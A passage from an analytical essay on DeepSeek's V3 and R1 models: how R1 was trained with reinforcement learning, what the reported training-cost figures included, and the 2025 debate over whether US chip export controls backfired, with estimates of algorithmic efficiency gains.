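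The four-server limit is a less obvious case. Zhao and colleagues present it as a design for the H800, and some details fit that chip. The H800's links inside a server are about 3.2 times as fast as the network in practice, so a token can reach about 3.2 experts in each server without extra delay. But the limit reduces traffic on the network between servers, which the rule had not slowed. Meta's H100 clusters had the same network speed of 400 gigabits a second per chip. Since the H100 also has faster links inside the server, keeping tokens within a few servers would be at least as useful on an H100 cluster.

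The biggest saving came from using a mixture of experts, and it is the hardest to attribute to slow links between chips. A mixture of experts needs more communication than a dense model, so a lab worried only about its interconnect would have had a reason to avoid it.

Chip counts support the claim better. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in an interview Tony quotes that the company's problem was access to high-end chips, not money. Meta had 16,000 H100s, so it could use a wasteful but predictable design. The Llama run would have taken DeepSeek almost two years on about 2,000 H800s at the V3 rate. A lab with so few chips has to save operations to train a model of this quality. But the same would be true of a small lab in France or California with the same number of chips, and High-Flyer's engineers were building cheaply before there were any controls.

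The controls probably explain some of the engineering that kept V3's chips busy, and they may have made DeepSeek more interested in a sparse design it had other reasons to choose. There is little evidence that the controls caused the tenfold saving in operations. Most of these methods work at least as well on better chips, and DeepSeek published them, so an American lab that adopts them also gains and has more compute to apply them to.

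### How DeepSeek made R1 from V3

R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the lab trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the pre-trained V3 using only reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards successful attempts. The lab gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to learn from.

The problems had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek collected 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus some software bugs to fix. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. For a mathematics problem, the program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning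 and answer in the right places.

At each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The software then compared every attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and only correctness is rewarded, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in each update. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method works only with a model that can already solve some of the problems.

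At the start of reinforcement learning, V3 solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. After 10,400 steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9 per cent. Its answers had also become much longer, with more checking and backtracking, although neither was directly rewarded.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept the correct ones, and combined them with other material into about 800,000 training examples. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general questions too. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 39.2 for V3 and 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model.

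All this took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 per cent of what V3 had needed. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of them, R1 for 41,000, and creating the examples for 5,000.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used so few chip-hours mainly because the model generated relatively little text. It made about 5.3 million attempts at problems, which DeepSeek capped at 32,768 tokens each for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every attempt had reached the limit, the total would have been about 0.21 trillion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the text in V3's pre-training. R1-Zero started with the knowledge V3 had gained in pre-training, so DeepSeek had already spent the chip-hours needed to acquire it.

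The method also saved compute. The standard algorithm, PPO, uses a second model to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is going, and that model is usually about as large as the first. DeepSeek's method compares attempts within a group instead, so it doesn't need the second model. DeepSeek also used no model to judge answers to the reasoning problems. V3's design made the attempts easier to generate, because it activates few parameters and stores little for each earlier token. V3 can also predict one extra token ahead and check the prediction, which Zhao and colleagues found made its output 1.8 times as fast.

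Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, though, used at least 480,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as pre-training, because a model can process existing text much faster than it can generate new text. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating attempts a critical bottleneck. Guo and colleagues add that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where checking each attempt takes a long time, and that R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. Extending the method to longer and harder tasks would take many more GPU-hours than R1 did.

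## What the $5.6 million and $294,000 figures counted

DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figures estimate what it would cost to rent the chips for that time, and DeepSeek does not say it paid either amount.

### DeepSeek's two cost tables

The V3 figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the R1 figures from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*.

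| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
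| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Both models | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The rental price is a reasonable guess. Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3 for chips of this kind, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

Just after giving the total, DeepSeek's V3 report says that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, engineers remove or change one part of a model to find out how much it contributes.

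The January 2025 version of the R1 paper gave no cost. The cost appeared in the version that *Nature* published in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and its supplement. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, which gives the 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours in the table. The total leaves out the preparatory experiments on A100s.

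The $294,000 also leaves out the cost of pre-training V3, the model R1 started from, so anyone repeating the work from scratch would have to pay for that first. The two figures add up to $5.87 million, which is roughly the rental value of the chip time in all the successful training runs behind R1. That sum includes $10,000 for V3's post-training, which doesn't strictly belong, but the two projects overlapped. DeepSeek used an earlier R1-series model to teach V3 some reasoning, and neither table lists the cost of training that model.

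Many readers missed that the $294,000 excluded the cost of the base model. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reported that training R1 had cost $294,000 "all told", and compared this with a forecast that future models might cost $100 billion. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* also gives R1's cost as $300,000, although the article explains that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model.

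### From one training run to a whole company

The cost of V3 depends on how much of DeepSeek's other spending is counted, and the narrowest definition covers only the final run. Gregory Allen of CSIS made this point to Congress in *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive* (2025), objecting to comparisons between DeepSeek's $5 million and the hundreds of millions that American firms spend on developing models. He was right about that, but he also said the figure excluded post-training, and the table includes 5,000 GPU-hours of it.

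Experiments add to the cost. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, guessed that the trials for V3's pre-training took two to four times as much compute as the run itself, which would add $11 million to $22 million. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was the same, its $5.87 million of final runs would imply a higher total, of $26 million to $61 million. This is a loose calculation, because those shares cover everything a company trains in a year and DeepSeek released other models in 2024.

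Other labs' records suggest where the compute goes. Interconnects, whose author worked on the American open model Tülu 3, reports that the team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on another American open model, reports running one stage of post-training at four learning rates, which set how far each correction moves the parameters. Each run took 256 chips for 36 hours. The four runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training. The Olmo team reported elapsed time instead of a single dollar figure, partly because GPU-hours for pre-training leave out this kind of work.

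Latent attention, which reduces the memory V3 needs for each conversation, took a DeepSeek team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues. Failed attempts at the final run probably added little to the cost, since DeepSeek says it never had to restart from an earlier point.

Staff cost money too. Interconnects counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and suggested their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. Patel and colleagues put the whole company at about 150 people and mention reports of offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates, so $10 million may be far too low. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say what the data cost. When V3 came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the company had described its 14.8 trillion tokens as high-quality and diverse but documented little else about them.

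The broadest definition of cost includes all the chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers available to DeepSeek cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate.

| What the figure includes | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of V3 and R1, at rental prices | $5.9 million | DeepSeek's tables |
| The above plus experiments and failed runs | about $17 million to $61 million | Interconnects' multiple and Denain and Wu's shares |
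| The above plus a year's pay | at least $27 million to $71 million | Interconnects' minimum for pay; no figure for data |
| Buying and running every chip | about $2.5 billion | Patel and colleagues' estimate |

The last line is so much larger because the estimate covers the whole disputed stock of about 60,000 chips, while V3's final run used 2,048 of them for two months. Most of the chips will also keep working for years, so only a small share of their price should count toward V3. The estimate leaves out salaries, as heise online points out, so it isn't a full account of the company's spending. Its accuracy also depends on the chip count.

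The two numbers are compatible, because a company can spend billions on a fleet of chips and use only a few million dollars' worth of chip time to train one model. Dividing $2.5 billion by 60,000 chips gives about $42,000 per chip. If both the servers and the operating costs cover four years, each chip costs about $1.20 an hour, and V3's share is $3.4 million. If the chips are busy only 60 per cent of the time, the cost rises to $2 per hour of use and V3's share to $5.6 million. The average is crude, because an H800 cost more than an older A100 and the published summary leaves out the period that the operating costs cover.

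Building DeepSeek's models cost more than $5.6 million, and DeepSeek never claimed otherwise. For a lab developing V3 without DeepSeek's earlier research, a better guess is tens of millions of dollars, provided it could rent the chips. Buying them would require more money up front, about $55 million for 2,048 chips in servers at the same average price.

### What comparable US runs cost

American labs publish less about their training than DeepSeek does. The best-known statement comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He wrote that the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, without help from any larger or more expensive model. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor and was arguing for stricter chip controls. But nobody else outside OpenAI or Google could speak from direct knowledge of what a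 leading American model cost to train, and the figure made Anthropic look less extravagant than people had assumed, not more capable.

Only outside estimates exist for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI put GPT-4o's final run at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the average speed of V3's chips and $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost $16 million to $81 million. For GPT-4.5, a much larger model, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the GPU-hours for gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

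| Model | Release | GPU-hours | Final run at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8 million to 40 million (estimate) | $16 million to $81 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | not published | "a few $10M's" (Amodei's own figure) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.84 million | $62 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 86 million to 396 million (estimate) | $173 million to $792 million |
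| gpt-oss (120 billion parameters) | August 2025 | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |

V3's final run was therefore cheaper than those of the American models it competed with, probably by a factor of 3 to 15. That gap is large, but much smaller than the ones claimed in early 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. At that ratio, the others would have cost about $280 million each, which is plausible for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-4o or Llama.

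The most inflated ratios came from comparing DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole budget. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, roughly 900 times the V3 figure. A fair comparison would use DeepSeek's research budget, which is unknown. Interconnects guessed that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost about $500 million, including staff. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US labs. If Interconnects was about right, OpenAI's research compute alone cost about ten times as much as all of DeepSeek's operations, so Amodei's description doesn't fit OpenAI.

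Sam Altman said in 2023 that training a foundation model had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. CTV News included the remark in a report on the $294,000 figure, but the two amounts are hard to compare because Altman didn't say whether he was counting only a final run.

R1's figure is low but not strange, though there are fewer models to compare it with because OpenAI has not published the cost of o1. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's reasoning models needed between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as the models they were built on. R1 took 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as V3, well within that range. MiniMax later trained its M1 reasoning model on 512 H800s for three weeks and said this reinforcement learning cost $530,000.

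DeepSeek's prices are very weak evidence of what training cost, though some readers took them as a sign that it was cheap. A price depends on the cost of running the model and on how much the seller wants to earn or is willing to lose. At launch, R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1. In its analysis of R1, Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

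### What outsiders could check

In January 2025 many people suspected that DeepSeek had lied about V3's training cost. Outsiders can test this by estimating how much computation the training should have needed. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters. Epoch AI put that count and the reported amount of text into the rule of thumb for training FLOP. Assuming a version of the H800 with a lower top speed than the H100's, it found that the chips had run at about 23 per cent of their maximum 8-bit speed. This is an ordinary level, and Epoch AI's analyst thought the reported cost was "if anything high". DeepSeek could have claimed much greater efficiency without arousing suspicion.

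Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument but noted that the number of tokens of training text, unlike the size of the model, could not be verified. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated it using a rule of thumb from earlier research, about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of V3's size. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion. The paper then predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper chip time. The match gives mild support to DeepSeek's figures, but developers often depart from the rule. Meta, for example, used nearly 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B.

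Training cost rises in proportion to the amount of text, so even a large error in the reported amount would leave V3 well below Llama's $62 million. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text, V3 would have cost about $11 million. To reach Llama's cost, DeepSeek would have had to train on more than 160 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Meta used.

Outside estimates of R1 were less accurate in their details. Before DeepSeek published its figure, Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million. The main unknown was the number of attempts at problems, which Epoch AI assumed was about 524 million. DeepSeek later reported settings that imply about 5.3 million for R1-Zero, a hundredth as many, yet the cost was lower by a factor of only 3.4. Each attempt must have taken far more chip time than Epoch AI had assumed, partly because the real attempts could be much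 longer. The two errors mostly cancelled out, so the cost estimate was about right.

Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal that the company had more chips than it admitted. The compute figure published later was small enough for a quarter of V3's reported cluster to handle. DeepSeek may still have undisclosed chips, but R1 is no longer a reason to think so.

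During peer review, according to Scientific American, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, and told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This matters for the cost because a lab that trains on a rival's outputs avoids some of the work of producing good examples. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure DeepSeek's account was true, but said other labs' attempts to repeat the method suggested it would work without such copying. Referees don't inspect a company's machine logs, so the reported GPU-hours still depend on DeepSeek's word.

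There is little evidence that the figure was false. Several people calculated what a model like V3 should need, and their results were close to what DeepSeek reported. No outsider has directly confirmed the number or quantified the experiments that preceded the training run.

### Whether V3 broke the trend

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, as developers find better methods and make better use of their chips. V3's low cost is remarkable only if it was lower than this trend predicted.

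Amodei argued that V3 was not ahead of the trend in falling training costs. He guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost a quarter to a third as much as those models had. He also judged that V3 was somewhat worse than they were, and that matching them would have taken about twice the compute. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they had. That would put V3 on trend if Sonnet had cost $45 million, and behind it if Sonnet had cost less.

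The argument is sound, but its result depends on two numbers that Amodei supplied himself. His guess of a fourfold annual fall is higher than the Epoch AI trend estimate of about threefold, and much higher than the 1.68-fold that his own team had published in 2020. The older figure is probably out of date and covers only better algorithms. The twofold gap in quality is his personal judgement of a competitor's model, which DeepSeek described as comparable to Sonnet. Suppose Sonnet cost $30 million and was a year older than V3. The trend then predicts these costs for V3:

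| Yearly fall in cost | If V3 was worse by a factor of two | If V3 was as good as Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |
| 3-fold | $5.0 million | $10 million |
| 1.68-fold | $8.9 million | $18 million |

The reported $5.6 million is one and a half times the lowest of these predictions and a third of the highest. The two training runs were also somewhat less than a year apart, which makes V3 look slightly better. V3 was probably on the trend or moderately ahead of it.

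V3 performed better than Llama at a tenth of the cost only five months later, but this is weaker evidence for a break than it looks, because Llama's dense design made it a poor guide to what was possible in mid-2024. The best guess of Epoch AI's analyst was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. Those labs don't publish the figures needed to confirm this.

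Patel and colleagues also thought V3 fitted the usual pattern of falling costs, but they credited DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and capability first. They expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss took fewer GPU-hours to train than V3, which suggests that American labs could train at this scale too. However, gpt-oss is a smaller model, and OpenAI hasn't said how much text it was trained on.

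R1 was cheap for a different reason. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He guessed that making R1 from V3 had been very cheap, which the $294,000 figure later confirmed. He also expected companies to quickly raise their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions, so R1's cost was a poor guide to the cost of later reasoning models.

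## The argument over the controls in early 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. By 27 January its free app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded on Apple's US store, and investors were selling technology shares around the world.

### The sell-off and the first verdicts

Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 per cent that Monday. Reuters put the loss in market value at $592.7 billion, a one-day record for a Wall Street stock. Investors feared that labs would buy fewer chips if good models needed fewer. Amodei called the fall "baffling", and technology companies' later spending plans support his view. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50 per cent more than in 2024. Amazon's rental price for H100s also rose as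 customers rushed to run DeepSeek's models.

Part of the excitement about R1 had little to do with chips. Amodei suspects that one of the main reasons for the attention was that R1 showed users its reasoning, while OpenAI's o1 showed only the answer.

Commentators were quick to judge the controls. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), writing mainly about V3, concluded in *China's DeepSeek Shows Why Trump's Trade War Will Be Hard to Win* that the restrictions had sped up the development of AI that doesn't rely on the best chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. In *When Tech Bans Stimulate More Than Stymie China*, Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, saw proof that necessity is the mother of invention. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2025) wrote that the restrictions "had the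 opposite effect". A commentary in The Japan Times on 4 February 2025 was more cautious and said it was premature to conclude that US policy had failed.

### The argument that the controls had backfired

Brookings published one of the fuller versions of this argument on 29 January. It argued that engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently, and that by making chips scarce, the controls forced DeepSeek to find ways of training with fewer. Brookings was sure that other Chinese labs were doing the same. It also thought China would inevitably learn to make leading chips itself, and would then have both the chips and the efficient methods. It concluded that the United States should try to stay ahead by investing at home instead of trying to hold China back.

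Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, reached the same verdict for a different reason. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters in Taipei in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster, and pushed buyers towards home-grown alternatives. Huang had an obvious commercial interest. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 to 50 per cent during Joe Biden's presidency, according to the BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'*. That drop is also some evidence for his claim, although a ban on Nvidia's best chips would have reduced its share even if the Chinese alternatives were poor.

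Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors and says they did not influence the article. It is hard to say which policy would suit them, because they compete with Chinese companies for Nvidia's chips.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that scarcity caused the efficiency. Most of V3's methods would have been just as useful on an H100. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, points out that every leading lab already had a strong financial motive to save compute. RAND researchers Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that if having less compute led to better research, small start-ups would be ahead of the companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips.

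Finding efficient methods also takes a lot of compute. Writing in ChinaTalk, Heim and Sihao Huang suggested that DeepSeek had been able to learn to use fewer chips because it already had 10,000 A100s, which allowed plenty of trial and error. A review by a University of Chicago team, which Epoch AI published, supports this view. It found that the largest past advances in AI methods had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test.

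Even if scarcity prompted some of the inventions, Chinese labs might have done better with more chips. Allen thought that without the controls, China might already have been ahead of the United States. He also noted that Nvidia was selling every chip it could get made, so each one sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one.

These replies are less effective against Jensen Huang's argument, because a Chinese chipmaker gains customers when its main foreign competitor can't sell to them, while a lab gains little from a shortage of chips. Lin and Heim answered that Huawei was falling further behind. Its 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation.

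### The argument that the controls had not yet taken effect

Allen and Heim thought the critics had judged too early. Heim and Sihao Huang dated the first real restriction to October 2023, when the US government banned the H800. Since V3 ran on a type of chip sold legally before then, they expected the ban to hurt only once labs had to replace or expand their data centres. In January 2025 Chinese companies were still running clusters of tens of thousands of older chips, while US companies were building clusters of hundreds of thousands.

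All three wrote as policy researchers, not as sellers of chips or models. Allen had spent three years at the US Defense Department's AI centre, as he noted in his testimony to Congress.

Lin and Heim also considered what would have happened if Washington had banned the H800 from the start. DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which they say have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. At that rate, 2,048 chips would have taken about 380 days instead of 57. But SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s, though that figure is disputed. If those chips ran as efficiently as the H800s, they could have trained V3 in about 26 days. An earlier ban on the H800 would have made V3 more expensive, but a company that could buy H20s in bulk could still have trained it. Lin and Heim wanted Washington to restrict the H20 as well.

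Allen saw signs that the controls were already having some effect. After its app became popular, DeepSeek suffered widespread outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely. That is plausible, but such a shortage can't be attributed to the controls alone. OpenAI, which could buy any chip it wanted, also had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it had too few chips.

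The argument that the controls take time to work needs a date by which the effect should appear, and neither Allen nor Heim gave one. Without a date, defenders of the controls can blame every Chinese success on the latest of the many gaps in the rules. For example, reports of a planned ban on sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, appeared in July 2024. The ban came in December, so Chinese companies had five months to stockpile the memory. If every rule arrives late, Chinese labs may never face the controls as their designers intended.

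Allen conceded that there was "some merit" to parts of the claim that the controls had failed. He wrote that the controls would work in future only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and stopped Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. He thought both would be extremely difficult.

### The argument that efficiency makes chips more valuable

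Amodei also denied that the controls had failed, but his main argument was about what labs do with the compute they save. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. A method that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 60 per cent model to $50 million. Amodei argued that better models are so valuable that labs still spend the full $100 million, or more, to train a model that solves more than 60 per cent of the tasks.

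On this view, efficient methods increase demand for chips. Allen makes the same point by citing Jevons' paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise its total consumption.

Amodei then argued that American and Chinese labs would both adopt the new methods, so the side with more chips would train the better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected several US companies to have that many chips, but thought the controls would determine whether Chinese companies did too. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, he reasoned, but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

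Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese labs for customers. If Allen is right that Nvidia's supply is limited, Anthropic also gains directly from controls that leave more chips for American buyers.

Amodei himself wrote that DeepSeek had not been "substantially more resource-constrained" than US labs, and guessed that those labs had only two or three times as many chips as the 50,000 DeepSeek reportedly had. If so, V3 is weak evidence of how well a lab can cope with a severe shortage. It is then also poor evidence that the controls failed, but the controls hadn't held DeepSeek back much either.

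The argument also depends on how much extra capability is worth. A cheap model may be good enough for many military and commercial uses, and chip controls can't keep that level of capability from China for long. Heim and Sihao Huang accepted that AI capabilities would spread despite the controls, which could only delay this. They expected the controls to matter most for uses that require running models on a huge scale, such as mass surveillance.

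### How efficiency gains affect leaders and followers

These arguments disagree partly about who benefits when a method saves compute. Researchers often multiply the two inputs together, as Epoch AI explains:

effective compute = physical compute × compute efficiency

A lab can therefore make up for having a third as many chips by being three times as efficient, provided its competitor doesn't become more efficient too.

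Heim had worked on this problem before DeepSeek's success. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two results of any gain in efficiency, using terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the developers with the largest budgets. Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as:

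performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ is the amount of computation a developer gets for its money, and fₐ is the performance it gets from that computation. Chip controls lower fₕ for Chinese labs because they have to buy weaker or smuggled chips. DeepSeek's methods raised fₐ.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of physical compute and a follower has 10. As in Amodei's example, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 points to a model's score, and 100 units give a score of 60. A new method then triples efficiency.

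| Who adopts the method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Both | 300 | 30 | 69.5 | 49.5 |
| Only the follower | 100 | 30 | 60 | 49.5 |
| Only the leader | 300 | 10 | 69.5 | 40 |

If both adopt the method, the follower gets much closer to the leader's old score of 60, but the leader also improves and is still 20 points ahead. If only the follower adopts it, the gap falls to 10.5 points. The follower would need a tenfold gain to match the leader, and would have to keep the leader from copying it.

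Because DeepSeek published its methods, both sides can gain from them. If American labs were slow to adopt a method, Chinese labs could be the only ones to benefit, but only for a while. American labs are more likely to keep gains to themselves because they publish less. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

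Pilz and colleagues also identify conditions that help followers. If performance has a ceiling, the leader gains little from further efficiency while others catch up. In the example, if no model could score above 60, two threefold gains would take the follower to 59. Followers also benefit when a leading developer releases its model's parameters, because they no longer need to train a model of that quality themselves.

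The same reasoning can convert a shortage of compute into a lag. Suppose efficiency triples every year for everyone and the follower's stock of chips never grows. The follower then needs about 25 months to multiply its effective compute by ten and reach the leader's present level. If its physical compute also grows 4.6-fold a year, the Epoch AI trend rate, it needs only about 10.5 months. Freezing the follower's chip stock would therefore delay it by more than a year, but efficiency gains would still bring it to that level.

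### How fast efficiency improves

How long such a delay lasts depends on how quickly methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

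Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests into one scale of capability. It used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. By this estimate, methods improved sixfold a year, but the results ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family used and on statistical error.

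*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates how fast the training compute needed to match earlier models' capabilities falls. Its two ways of averaging the data give 16-fold and 60-fold a year, and it forecasts about 20-fold over the following year. This is the most relevant rate for a lab that is behind, but it may reflect more than better methods, because a lab can also catch up with less compute by training on a stronger model's answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models made that way for this reason.

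| Estimate | Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 27 months (17 to 47) |
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 15 months (7 to never) |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

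The last column assumes that the follower has access to every improvement and that its stock of chips doesn't grow. At the 2024 rate, a tenfold shortage of compute delays a lab by more than two years, but at MIRI's rates it delays the lab by less than a year. That range is too wide to settle the argument over the controls.

The 2025 study by Ho, Denain and colleagues also gives a rough estimate of how much a lab could improve without new chips. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the study's capability scale, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3. A lab with a fixed amount of compute could therefore improve at a little over half the leaders' pace. The estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the lab's pace could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths of the leaders'.

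All these calculations assume that a new method helps large and small developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small models one at a time. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. At small scale, they could account for less than 100-fold of this, even after including methods they hadn't tested themselves. Most of the rest appeared only at large scale and came mainly from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

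This result suggests that developers with more compute get more out of some new methods, which supports Amodei's argument. But the team trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to much larger ones. DeepSeek had also adopted the transformer long before V3 and trained with enough compute to benefit from it. The finding is a reason to doubt that efficiency always helps the side with fewer chips, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's own methods work better for labs with more compute.

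*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) comes closer to supporting the followers' case, finding that better methods matter most for models below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge fell 50-fold over the period studied, or close to 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Shared methods and companies' private ones contributed equally to these reductions, so followers can get much of the benefit but not all.

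The newer estimates also allow a better test of Amodei's claim that V3 was on the existing trend. Suppose again that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, and that its training run and V3's were about nine months apart, as Amodei's dates suggest. Efficiency would then have had to improve about 9.4-fold a year if V3 was as good as Sonnet, or 3.7-fold if it was worse by a factor of two.

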